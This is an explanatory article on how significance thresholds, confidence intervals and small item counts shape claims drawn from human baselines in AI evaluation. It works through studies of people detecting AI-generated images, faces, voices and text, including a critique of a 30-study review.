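# Human baselines in AI evaluation: how significance thresholds and small item counts shape the claims

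## What a human baseline is and the statistics needed to read one

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task. Researchers compare an AI model's score with it because the score is hard to interpret alone. For example, 70% correct on a set of physics problems is poor if most physicists reach 95%, but impressive if most reach 40%. Claims that a model is "human-level", "above experts" or "superhuman" all rest on a comparison like this.

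To build a baseline, researchers choose a set of items, recruit people, set the conditions and summarize the answers as a number. An item is one scored question, image, problem, game or case. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Anna Ivanova, 2024) advises researchers to give people the exact items and wording the model received, keep the conditions similar, and specify which human population serves as the reference. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. It calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, response format and tools as the model.

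Few baselines look like that. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI researchers tend to recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, so "human-level" depends on the sample as well as on the benchmark. Some studies are open about this. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning for models that process images, had 30 adults answer the same 60 items. It describes the group as a convenience sample for checking whether the benchmark is interpretable, not for estimating what people in general can do.

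*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of language-understanding benchmarks, found no real evidence that the models of its day were superhuman. It added that nobody could claim that they were not, either, without experiments under the right conditions. Models have improved greatly since then, but a badly built baseline still can't support either claim.

### The average person, most individuals, and the group

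A model can outdo people in three senses. It can beat the average person, meaning its score exceeds the mean individual score. It can beat most individuals, meaning more than half of them scored lower. Or it can beat what a group can do together, which is measured by a pooled human score that credits the group with an item if any member, or a set number of members, solved it.

Two invented examples show how much average, individual and pooled scores can differ. In the first, five people score 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 20%. Their average is 76%, so a model that scores 80% beats the average but scores lower than four of the five people. In the second, five people take a ten-item test, each person solves six items, and exactly three people solve each item. The average and every individual score are 60%, so a model that scores 70% beats all five people. Yet the pooled score is 100%, even if an item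 counts as solved only when a majority solves it.

Published results mix these senses. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, used a task in which participants list unrelated words and a program calculates how distant their meanings are. One sentence of the abstract says that GPT-4 "outperforms 96% of humans", which is a claim about individuals, and that GPT-3.5-turbo exceeds the average human level, which is a claim about a mean. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) reports the two separately. On a related word-association test, leading models did not differ significantly from general groups of people (p = 0.52), while the best person scored 0.8501 and the best model 0.8251. These results could be reported as "AI matches humans" or "humans still ahead", but neither claim is fully supported. The first would need an equivalence test, which checks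 whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, because a nonsignificant difference does not establish equality. The second depends partly on sample size, because the best score tends to rise with the number of people tested.

For that reason Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of people whom a system outperforms. They treat a score above the median, a score at the 99th percentile and a score above the sample maximum as different achievements, and they caution that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Romero and colleagues go further, proposing to replace the single average with scales whose levels each represent a share of the world's population. On a scale with base 10, one person in ten can solve a level 1 item and one in a hundred can solve a level 2 item. Their method uses language models to extrapolate from test takers to everybody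 else, so the human baseline is partly a model's estimate.

The way a study divides its items among participants can also limit the conclusions its human figure supports. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for models that process sound, recruited 24 people for 640 items and divided the items so that each group of seven people covered the whole set. Each item received two to five answers, and its human score is their average. The overall human figure for auditory processing, 64.0%, therefore estimates average performance. It is not any one participant's score, and readers can't use it to work out how many individuals a model beats.

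Pooled scores also rise with the size of the group. If each member has a 30% chance of solving an item, independently of the others, then at least one of five members solves it 83% of the time. The natural comparison is with a model that also gets five attempts and receives credit if any of them succeeds. Comparing a pooled human score with a model's single attempt, or one person with the best of many model runs, favors the side that had more attempts.

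### Testing one person against chance

Many studies need to establish whether a particular person can do a task at all, for instance whether somebody can tell AI-made images from photographs. With two options per item the chance level, the score expected from guessing, is 50%, and some guessers will do better than that by luck. Researchers therefore set a per-person cutoff: the lowest score that a guesser would reach at most 5% of the time. In symbols, for n items it is the smallest k for which

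P(X ≥ k) ≤ 0.05,

where X is the number of correct answers that guessing produces. X follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in n coin tosses. The test is one-sided, since only unusually high scores count.

On ten items, a guesser can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has ten right and ten patterns have nine right, so the probability of nine or more is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. Another 45 patterns have eight right, which brings the probability of eight or more to 5.5%, just over the 5% limit, so the cutoff is nine.

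The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last two columns show statistical power, which here is the probability that a person with real ability reaches the cutoff.

| Two-option items | Correct answers needed | A guesser passes | A person with 60% true accuracy passes | A person with 75% true accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no score is enough | – | – | – |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 8% | 24% |
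| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 5% | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 13% | 62% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% | 34% | 97% |
| 100 | 59 | 4.4% | 62% | over 99.9% |

With four two-choice items, a guesser gets all four right one time in 16, or 6.25%, so even a perfect score is not significant at the 5% level. Tests with five and ten items are about equally poor at detecting a person with 75% accuracy. Scores come in whole numbers, so the ten-item cutoff has to be set where a guesser would pass much less than 5% of the time.

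The power columns are the ones that reports most often leave out. On a ten-item test, about three in four people who are right 75% of the time will fail the cutoff. If few participants pass, the ability may be rare, or the study may have used too few items to detect it. The number of passes is therefore a poor measure of prevalence, the share of a population that has an ability. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) shows how to estimate prevalence separately. Passing shows only that a person does better than guessing. Someone who gets 59 of 100 items right passes, despite getting 41 wrong.

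The rule extends to other chance levels. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding* applied it to three-class classifiers, each using one person's brain recordings. With a chance level of one third, the cutoff was 115 correct out of 300, or 38.3%. For a participant who stopped after 150 trials, it was 61 correct, or 40.7%, because a shorter test needs a higher percentage. A stricter significance level also raises the cutoff. In *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, accuracy over 200 two-option trials must exceed 56% at the 5% level, 58% at the 1% level and 61% at the 0.1% level.

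A person's score can also be compared with a reference other than chance, such as a model's score. Suppose a model's accuracy is exactly 80%. A person as accurate as the model will get a perfect score on a ten-item test 10.7% of the time, so even a perfect score isn't significantly better than the model's. The finding that "no participant significantly outperformed the model" is then guaranteed by the test's length. On a 20-item test, only a perfect score is significantly better.

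### Confidence intervals for a proportion

A cutoff yields a yes or a no. A confidence interval gives a range of values compatible with the data, and its builders design it to cover the true value at a stated rate, usually 95% of the times that anyone repeats the procedure. The usual textbook formula for a proportion p̂ from n items is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items have too few observations for the formula to be safe. Such benchmarks are becoming more common because expert-written questions are expensive.

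The formula fails visibly when scores are at or near 100%. If a model gets every item right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the result were certain. If the score is close to 100%, the upper end of the interval passes 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. The intervals are also too narrow, which is harder to see. The team simulated 80,000 small evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, each with a known true accuracy, and counted how often each type of interval contained it. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, were also unreliable.

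One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. For k correct answers out of n it runs between the two values of

( k + z²/2 ± z × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² ),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The textbook formula calculates the margin of error as though the observed score were the true accuracy. Wilson's method instead takes each possible true accuracy in turn, works out the margin of error that would hold if it were correct, and keeps those values from which the observed score is not too far away. In effect the centre of the interval moves toward 50%, as though the test had about two extra right answers and two extra wrong ones, and the effect fades as n grows.

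| Score | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 75 of 100 | 67% to 83% | 66% to 82% |

The top row shows that the choice of formula can change a conclusion. For a person who scores 8 of 10, the textbook interval excludes 50%, which implies the person is better than chance. The Wilson interval includes 50%, so the person might be guessing, and the exact calculation above leads to the same conclusion. An interval and a significance test can also disagree. A score of 59 of 100 passes the one-sided test at 5%, but its Wilson interval runs from 49% to 68% and includes chance, because a 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.

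Bowyer and colleagues agree that the textbook formula works well when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the better methods are just as easy to apply and no worse on large benchmarks, so there is no reason to guess whether n is large enough. That seems right for a single proportion, but Wilson's method still assumes that the items are independent. If ten questions concern the same text, a reader who misunderstands the text may get all ten wrong. In the team's simulations of such clustered questions, only an interval that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every size. They also know of no obvious conventional interval for "at least one success in K attempts" over a whole benchmark, and a pooled human score raises much the same difficulty.

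### Many tests at once

The 5% limit applies to one test. A study that tests each participant separately runs many tests, and the chance that at least one participant passes by luck grows with the number of participants. This is called the multiple comparisons problem. If 20 guessers each answer ten items, the probability that at least one gets nine or more correct is 1 − (1 − 0.0107)²⁰, or 19%. With 100 guessers it is 66%. A report that "some participants could tell the difference" may therefore reflect only luck.

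The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With m tests, each p-value must be at most 0.05/m, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, a study of brain recordings from patients with spinal cord injury, tested two features in each of seven conditions. These 14 tests lowered the significance level to 0.0036, which raised the required score from 167 to 175 correct out of 300.

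The correction is tolerable with 300 trials per test, where it requires eight more correct answers, but prohibitive with ten items. For 20 people the corrected level is 0.25%, which only a perfect score meets, and a person with 75% true accuracy gets a perfect score 5.6% of the time. With 52 or more participants, even ten out of ten is not enough. When the tests concern group averages, researchers can compensate for the correction by recruiting more participants. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) made three comparisons within each group of people or models, at a level of 0.017. It calculated that detecting a medium-sized effect 80% of the time required 38 participants per group, compared with about 27 without the correction. The study had 172 people, so the correction made little difference.

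The Holm correction gives the same protection and loses less power. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose ten people each answer 20 two-option items. Two score 17, one scores 16, one scores 15, and the rest score 14 or less. A guesser has a probability of 0.0013 of scoring at least 17, 0.0059 of scoring at least 16, and 0.0207 of scoring at least 15.

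- Without correction, all four of the named scores are significant.
- Under Bonferroni the level is 0.005 for everyone, and only the two people with 17 remain.
- Under Holm, both 17s pass (against 0.005 and 0.0056), the 16 passes against 0.05/8 = 0.0063, and the 15 fails against 0.05/7 = 0.0071. Three people remain.

How much correction for multiple testing a study needs depends on its claim. A claim that the group scored above chance on average takes one test and needs no correction. A claim that at least one person can do the task needs the full correction for everyone tested, including people the headline doesn't mention.

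### People and items are both samples

When 30 people each answer 60 items, a confidence interval calculated with n = 1,800 will be far too narrow, because the answers are not independent. Answers from the same person are related, as are answers to the same item. Readers usually want to know how people in general perform on tasks of this kind, so the interval has to include the uncertainty from sampling both people and items.

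Testing more people reduces only part of the uncertainty in a human baseline. Suppose the share of people who can solve an item varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If ten items are drawn at random from a large pool of possible items, their average difficulty has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points (1.96 × 20/√10), whether 50 people or 50,000 take the test. A hundred items would cut that margin to about 4 points. Adding participants also raises statistical power only up to a ceiling set by the items, and that ceiling can be low when there are few of them. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* concludes that researchers who repeat such a study should use new items as well as new people, and often need more items than the original study used.

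Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates 22 language models on three benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all items of a similar kind. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of items, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not beyond it. Evidence that a model beats people on one test therefore may not support the claim that it beats them at that kind of task.

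When people and a model answer the same items, the difficulty of the items partly cancels out. A paired comparison is more precise when the same items are hard for both. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between how hard the question writers rated an item and how hard it was for the models. Where the two kinds of difficulty differ, a different selection of items could favour the other side.

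Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, simulated reaction-time experiments from eight large datasets, holding the total number of trials constant. For most of the 19 effects he examined, testing many people on few trials each gave more power than testing few people on many trials. He was studying the average effect in a population, in experiments where one trial is often much like another. That differs from an AI benchmark with a dozen elaborate problems, and from any study of what a particular person can do. Giving a thousand participants the same four two-option items may measure the group average on those items very precisely, but no participant can individually score significantly above chance.

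## Detecting AI-generated images: what a cutoff of nine out of ten shows

On ten two-option items, a person needs at least nine correct answers to score significantly above chance. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) compared thousands of visitors to a public website with this standard. The visitors saw one image at a time and judged whether it was a real photograph or generated by a diffusion model, the type of image generator behind Midjourney and similar products. In all, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments. The main phase of the experiment used 149 photographs and 450 generated images. Participants were right in 76% of judgments of generated images and 74% of judgments of photographs.

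Of these participants, 15,205 saw at least ten images, and 34% of them (about 5,170 people) got nine or more of their first ten right. If they had all been guessing, about 1% (about 163 people) would have done so. Kamali and colleagues concluded only that the generated images were not perfectly photorealistic, and this difference is easily large enough to support that.

Many of the participants who missed the cutoff must have been better than guessers, because the group as a whole was right 75% of the time. If a third of the participants had always been right and the rest had guessed, the group would have been right only about 67% of the time. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a third of people can spot AI images and two thirds can't.

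### Equal and unequal ability

If every participant had the same true accuracy of 75%, only 24% would pass, as the earlier table of cutoffs shows. The observed share is ten points higher. With 15,205 people, its margin of error is less than one point, so the gap is too large to be luck. Differences in ability can explain it, because roughly 34% of people will pass if true accuracies vary around 75% with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

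Differences between images are a less likely explanation. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 28% to 99%, but if each person sees a random selection, about 24% of equally able people would still pass. That share would rise only if some people got easier selections than others. This may have happened to some extent, because the team added more realistic images as the experiment went on.

The 75% is a bigger weakness because it comes from all judgments in the main phase, whereas the 34% describes the first ten images of people who stayed for at least ten. If every participant had the same true accuracy of 79%, about 34% would pass. The participants were volunteers who found the website by themselves, and those who were doing well may have been more likely to stay. The team also excluded anyone who failed to recognize an obviously generated image. Participants learned the right answer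 after each judgment and had unlimited time for the first five images. Longer viewing improved accuracy on generated images, from 72% after one second to 82% after 20 seconds. Inexperience may instead have lowered their accuracy, since newcomers called 63% of images fake, a bias that shrank after a few images.

Kamali and colleagues dropped 72 easy images, which people identified correctly more than 90% of the time. This removed 14% of all observations. They did so for all their accuracy analyses, so the 34% and the 75% should refer to the same images. If the easy images had counted toward the 34% but not the 75%, the relevant average would be 77% or 78%. Equal ability would then produce a pass share of about 30%, and more than half of the excess would disappear.

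Even the 1% figure for guessers assumes that they are right half the time. Until May 2024 the website did not balance real and generated images, and three quarters of the full set were generated. On images drawn in that proportion, someone who always answered "AI" would be right 75% of the time and would score at least nine out of ten 24% of the time. Kamali and colleagues found that average accuracy stayed at 75% when they left out the early data, but that check doesn't show whether the share of people who passed also stayed the same.

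The 34% is therefore weak evidence that people differ in ability. The team released its data, so others can test this directly by calculating the average and spread of the 15,205 people's scores on those ten images. If everyone were equally able and 75% accurate, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 correct answers. A clearly larger one would indicate real differences.

### From the share who pass to prevalence

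Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, show how to relate the share of people who pass a test to the prevalence of an ability. Let a be the false-positive rate, which is the probability that a guesser passes. Let b be the test's sensitivity, the probability that a person with the ability passes. If the prevalence is g, the expected share who pass is

s = (1 − g)a + gb.

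The first term counts guessers who pass by luck and the second counts people with the ability who pass. Solving for g requires b, which is usually unknown and differs from person to person. Ince and colleagues therefore set b to 1, which gives a corrected share of

(s − a) / (1 − a).

For the website study this is (0.34 − 0.0107) / (1 − 0.0107), or 33%. It estimates the share of the population that would pass this test for a reason other than luck. Substituting the first formula for s gives a corrected share of g(b − a)/(1 − a). When a is small, this is close to g × b, the prevalence multiplied by the sensitivity. The corrected share is therefore a lower bound on the prevalence.

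The corrected share depends on the number of items because sensitivity does. If everyone had a true accuracy of 75%, everyone would have better-than-chance ability, but the corrected share would be 24% with ten images, 61% with 20 and 97% with 50.

The next table shows different populations that could each produce the observed 34%. For simplicity, some people in each population guess and all the others have the same accuracy.

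| True accuracy of people with the ability | Their chance of passing | Prevalence needed for 34% to pass | Average accuracy of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| 82% | 44% | 77% | 75% |
| 90% | 74% | 45% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 33% | 67% |

Only a prevalence of 77% also matches the 75% average. People's real abilities don't form two groups, so 77% is not a realistic estimate, but it shows how far the corrected share can fall below the prevalence.

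A frequentist analysis expresses the uncertainty about prevalence as a confidence interval, or as the lowest prevalence that the data do not reject. A Bayesian analysis starts by treating every prevalence as equally likely, then updates on the observed counts. Its most probable value equals the pass rate corrected for false positives, and it gives an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. If 24 of 30 people pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate, the estimate is 79%, with a 96% interval from 61% to 91%.

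For the website study, the interval would run only from about 32% to 34%. It is that narrow because so many people took part, and it doesn't account for the low sensitivity of a ten-image test. More participants would narrow the interval around the same figure, but more images per person would probably raise the figure. In simulations by Ince and colleagues, the number of trials per person affected the prevalence estimate more than the number of people did.

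### "Some people can" and "most people can"

Two null hypotheses are easy to confuse. The global null is that nobody in the population can do the task, and rejecting it supports the claim that some people can. Supporting the claim that most people can requires rejecting the majority null, which is that at most half can.

A few people are enough to reject the global null hypothesis that nobody has the ability. Under that hypothesis, the probability that three or more of five participants would pass at the 5% level is 0.0012. Ince and colleagues mistakenly give this value for two of five, but the probability of two or more is 0.023. The mistake matters because they present two of five as stronger evidence than a group average with p = 0.008, which would be true only if at least three had passed.

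The website study clearly rejects the global null. Its pass share of 34% is too low to reject the majority null, because 50.5% of people would pass if half the population had the ability and always passed. But the 34% doesn't show that most people lack the ability. If everyone had 75% accuracy, only 24% would pass, and no number of participants would be enough to reject the majority null. With ten images, rejecting it would require a shared accuracy above about 84%. With 20 images, 62% of people with 75% accuracy would pass, so a large study could reject the majority null.

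The study also cannot identify which individuals can detect AI-generated images. If 15,205 people guessed at random, about 15 would get all ten right. With a Bonferroni correction for that many people, an individual would need a perfect score on at least 19 images to show this ability.

### What an average can hide

Testing individuals can reveal a skilled minority that an average would hide. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to classify difficult images, 20 per session, and found an average accuracy of 54%. The average would be the same if everyone had a true accuracy of 54% or if a tenth of people were right 90% of the time and the rest guessed. In the second case, the paper's title would be wrong about that tenth. Individual scores could help distinguish these possibilities. With a cutoff of 15 out of 20, about 5% of people would pass if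 everyone had 54% accuracy, compared with about 12% if a tenth were skilled.

Ince and colleagues simulated a more extreme example with 50 people whose effects varied around zero, some positive and some negative. The average effect was not significant, yet 32 of the 50 people had significant individual results, and the estimated prevalence was 62%.

Testing individuals requires many trials per person, though. Ince and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this may be impossible when people learn during the task or when the effect depends on novelty. Unlike a single statistical model of the whole group, separate tests also can't pool information across people. And a cutoff discards information, since someone with eight correct answers counts the same as someone with two. The 2021 paper suggests estimating prevalence at a range of thresholds, which addresses this last problem.

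### Whether the skill lasts and carries over

One high score may be luck, so longer and repeated tests give better evidence of individual differences. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, built a test with 75 pairs of faces. Participants saw most pairs for 1.5 seconds and picked the real face. Of the 250 people in the first study, 100 repeated the test a week later, and their two scores correlated at 0.70. The test's internal consistency, a measure of how closely its items correlate with each other, was 0.80. A ten-pair version would have an internal consistency of only about 0.35 by the standard formula for shortened tests, so most of the variation in its scores would be noise.

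The best predictor of a high score was a general ability to tell similar objects apart, which the team measured with invented objects. It accounted for 14% to 23% of the variation in scores after correction for measurement error. Intelligence and experience with AI did not predict performance. In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), Gauthier calls object recognition "a stable trait". For face detection itself, the evidence shows stability only over one week and on the same faces.

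Those faces came from StyleGAN, an early generator. The team chose it because scores on newer faces might be too close to chance to reveal differences. Gauthier (2026) has since extended the work to faces made with ChatGPT-4o in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, and again reports that object recognition ability predicts performance.

People with exceptional face recognition, known as super-recognizers, also do better. *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, found that 36 super-recognizers outperformed a typical sample by 15%, but a group of motivated volunteers by only 7%. Roughly half of the advantage depended on the comparison group, which is a reason for caution about baselines built from website volunteers. The advantage may not extend to video. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites an earlier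 experiment in which super-recognizers did no better than other people on deepfake videos.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 people aged 18 to 30 classify 40 faces and 40 voice recordings. They were right about 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices. Scores on the two tasks correlated at about 0.15 (p = 0.053), with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.29. A modest relationship remains possible, so it is less clear whether the skill carries over from faces to voices than the paper's title, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, suggests.

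The voice test was also too noisy to reveal much. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 8.8 percentage points, and luck alone would produce about 7.9, so only around a fifth of the variance reflects lasting differences between people. The corresponding figures for faces are 11.6 and 7.5, which is further evidence that people differ in their ability to detect synthetic faces. With tests this noisy, even a single ability behind both tasks would produce a correlation of only about 0.34, so the observed 0.15 is compatible with a moderate underlying correlation of around 0.4.

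Ivory and colleagues concede that their design may partly explain the result. They also argue that a relationship explaining 2% of the variation would have little practical importance, but the percentage is so small partly because the tests are noisy. Either way, they are right to advise against assuming that an expert on synthetic faces is also an expert on synthetic voices.

### Which generators, and which people

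Kamali and colleagues tested images from Midjourney versions 5 and 6, Adobe Firefly Image 2 and Stable Diffusion, and they tie their findings to the technology of 2024. People do not always score lower on images from newer generators. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, used portraits made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and their 1,664 participants averaged 85%. Scores also depend heavily on which images are selected. Kamali and colleagues picked their 450 images from more than 3,000, and people found the selected images harder to detect than 84% of unselected ones made from the same prompts.

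Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 198 of the 2025 portraits to 19 AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8%. People in their twenties had averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%, so whether a weaker model outperforms people depends on which age group it is compared with. Kimi K3, for example, scored 80.9%, which was below the average for all participants but well above the average for people in their fifties.

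GPT-5.6 Sol beat the average of every age group, but the study can't establish whether some individuals are better than the model, because each person judged only 20 portraits. Someone whose true accuracy was exactly 92.8% would get all 20 right 22% of the time. Even a perfect score would be significantly above 92.8% only if the person judged at least 41 portraits.

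## Whether people can tell AI content from human content: a review of 30 studies

Detection research also covers voices and, most of all, text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies that asked people to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones, and concluded that people are generally unreliable detectors. The evidence supports this for many kinds of text, but the review's statistics make people look closer to guessing than some of the studies found.

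Ramos searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from 2025 and 2026. The search returned 22,541 records, sorted by relevance. Ramos screened the first 1,200 and stopped there because the last 100 of those contained nothing eligible. A study qualified if it was in English and gave enough data to calculate the share of correct classifications and the number of raters. Ramos read 44 promising studies in full and kept 30. Ramos acknowledges that Scopus may miss work in fast-moving areas of computer science.

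The review first tallies the studies by what their authors concluded. In 17 studies, with 2,285 participants, they expressed no confidence that people beat chance. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people did beat chance, and in the other seven they took no clear side. The review also tallies 34 accuracy figures by their confidence intervals, which Ramos calculated. Eight intervals lie entirely above 50% and one lies entirely below.

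The tallies conflict because two of the 17 pessimistic studies have an interval above 50%, while two of the six optimistic studies, each with only two raters, do not.

### Two raters who were almost always right

In *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two people read 100 personal statements for a physical therapy program, 50 written by applicants and 50 by Google's Gemini. One rater classified 97% correctly and the other 99%. On 100 two-option items, 59 correct answers are enough to pass the per-person cutoff. Someone guessing would get 97 or more right less than once in a trillion trillion attempts.

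The study is still not among the eight results counted as above 50%, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size in the Wilson interval. For a perfect score, the lower end of that interval is n/(n + z²). With two raters, that is 2/(2 + 3.84), or 34%, so even two people who never made a mistake would not count as better than chance. At an average of 98%, the interval runs from 33% to 100%.

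More generally, the interval lies above 50% only if average accuracy exceeds 0.5 + 0.98/√n, where n is the number of raters.

| Raters | Average accuracy needed for an interval above 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | no score is enough |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 300 | 56% |

Ten of the 30 studies had 20 raters or fewer, and none of them is among the eight.

In the other two-rater study, *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026), two expert poets judged one human poem and one that a language model wrote from the same prompt. Both identified the AI poem, which would happen a quarter of the time if they were guessing. This result rests on two judgments and the result of Goodman and colleagues on 200, but the two intervals are almost identical because the method does not account for the number of judgments.

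Ramos had reasons to count raters, since two people are a tiny sample of the population however many statements they read, and most of the studies published only pooled percentages. But it is a mistake to put the number of raters into a formula for outcomes that are either right or wrong, because a score of 97% is neither. Where individual scores are available, the interval should reflect how much they vary between raters. Here the scores are 97% and 99%, which gives a standard error of one point. With only two raters, a 95% interval must extend 12.7 standard errors on either side of the average, yet its lower end is still 85%. This calculation assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed and that the two raters are typical of a larger group, which two people can't establish. The study is therefore very strong evidence that these two raters could do the task, but weak evidence about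 admissions readers in general.

### Treating every judgment as independent

The opposite error is to use the total number of judgments as the sample size. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* reports 46.6% accuracy over 16,340 judgments and a chi-square statistic of 75.13, the value one gets by treating every judgment as independent. But a reader may misjudge several poems for the same reason, and a misleading poem misleads many readers.

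The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of judgments per rater and r is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent judgments would be equally informative. If r is 0, every judgment adds new information. If r is 1, each rater is either always right or always wrong, so further judgments add nothing and the effective number equals the number of raters. The intervals in the review are therefore the ones that would follow from r = 1.

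For example, in *Death of the Personal Statement* (2026), 17 people who read medical school applications made 325 judgments, about 19 each, and were right 56% of the time. Whether they beat chance depends on r, as the next table shows.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective number of judgments | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 325 | 50.6% to 61.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 171 | 48.5% to 63.2% |
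| 0.1 | 2.8 | 116 | 46.9% to 64.7% |
| 1 | 19.1 | 17 | 33.6% to 76.2% |

A correlation of 0.012 is enough to bring 50% back into the interval. With 309 essays in the study, few had more than one reader. In other studies, where many people judge the same few items, the same formula applies with m as the number of judgments per item. If the 16,340 poetry judgments had covered 100 poems, for instance, a correlation of about 0.11 between judgments of the same poem would make the result nonsignificant.

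Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, published enough detail to estimate r. Their 300 listeners each classified 40 recordings, 20 real and 20 cloned with a commercial tool. Accuracy on the clones averaged 60.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points between listeners. If all listeners had been equally good, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only 10.9 points. The ratio of the two variances is the design effect, about 2.3, which implies that r is about 0.07.

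The resulting interval for accuracy on clones is 59% to 63%. Treating all 6,000 judgments as independent would narrow it to 60% to 62%, and using the number of listeners as the sample size would widen it to 55% to 66%. All three intervals exclude chance, so the choice of method matters little with 300 people.

Part of this correlation arises because some listeners are more inclined to answer "AI" than others, which makes them more accurate on clones but less accurate on real voices. Across both kinds of clip, the published statistics imply an r of only about 0.015. That is still slightly too high for the application readers' result to hold, although a correlation from voices may not apply to essays.

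### When individual scores are available

Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, published each reader's results. Five medical professionals classified 125 reports on spine scans, 104 written by radiologists and 21 by ChatGPT-4o, with an average accuracy of 78%. If the five readers are treated as the sample, the Wilson interval runs from 36% to 96%, which includes 50%.

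However, 50% is a poor reference here, because a reader who called every report human would be right 83% of the time. Two readers with the same accuracy can also differ in skill. One radiology resident and the general practitioner both scored 65.6%. The resident labelled 14% of the AI reports and 24% of the human ones as AI, which shows no ability to tell them apart. The general practitioner labelled 81% of the AI reports and 38% of the human ones as AI, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

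Averaging each reader's accuracy on AI reports and on human reports makes 50% the chance level again. By that measure, the five readers scored 79%, 45%, 83%, 72% and 83%, so four of them could clearly tell the reports apart. An interval for the group average, based on the spread of the five scores, runs from 53% to 93%, which narrowly excludes chance.

Most of the other studies can't be corrected this way because they published only a pooled accuracy. That figure can hide a skilled minority, and r can't be calculated from it. Ramos lists this as a limitation of the review, noting that the estimates assume that participants perform similarly and may miss real differences in ability.

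### Why counting conclusions misleads

Counting how many studies found an effect treats a nonsignificant result as evidence against the effect. Suppose that everyone could identify AI content 60% of the time. If the sample size is the number of raters, a study would need at least 97 raters for the confidence interval around a 60% result to be entirely above 50%. Twenty of the 30 studies had fewer, and most of those would be counted as showing no ability. Adding more studies of the same size would only make the tally look more convincing.

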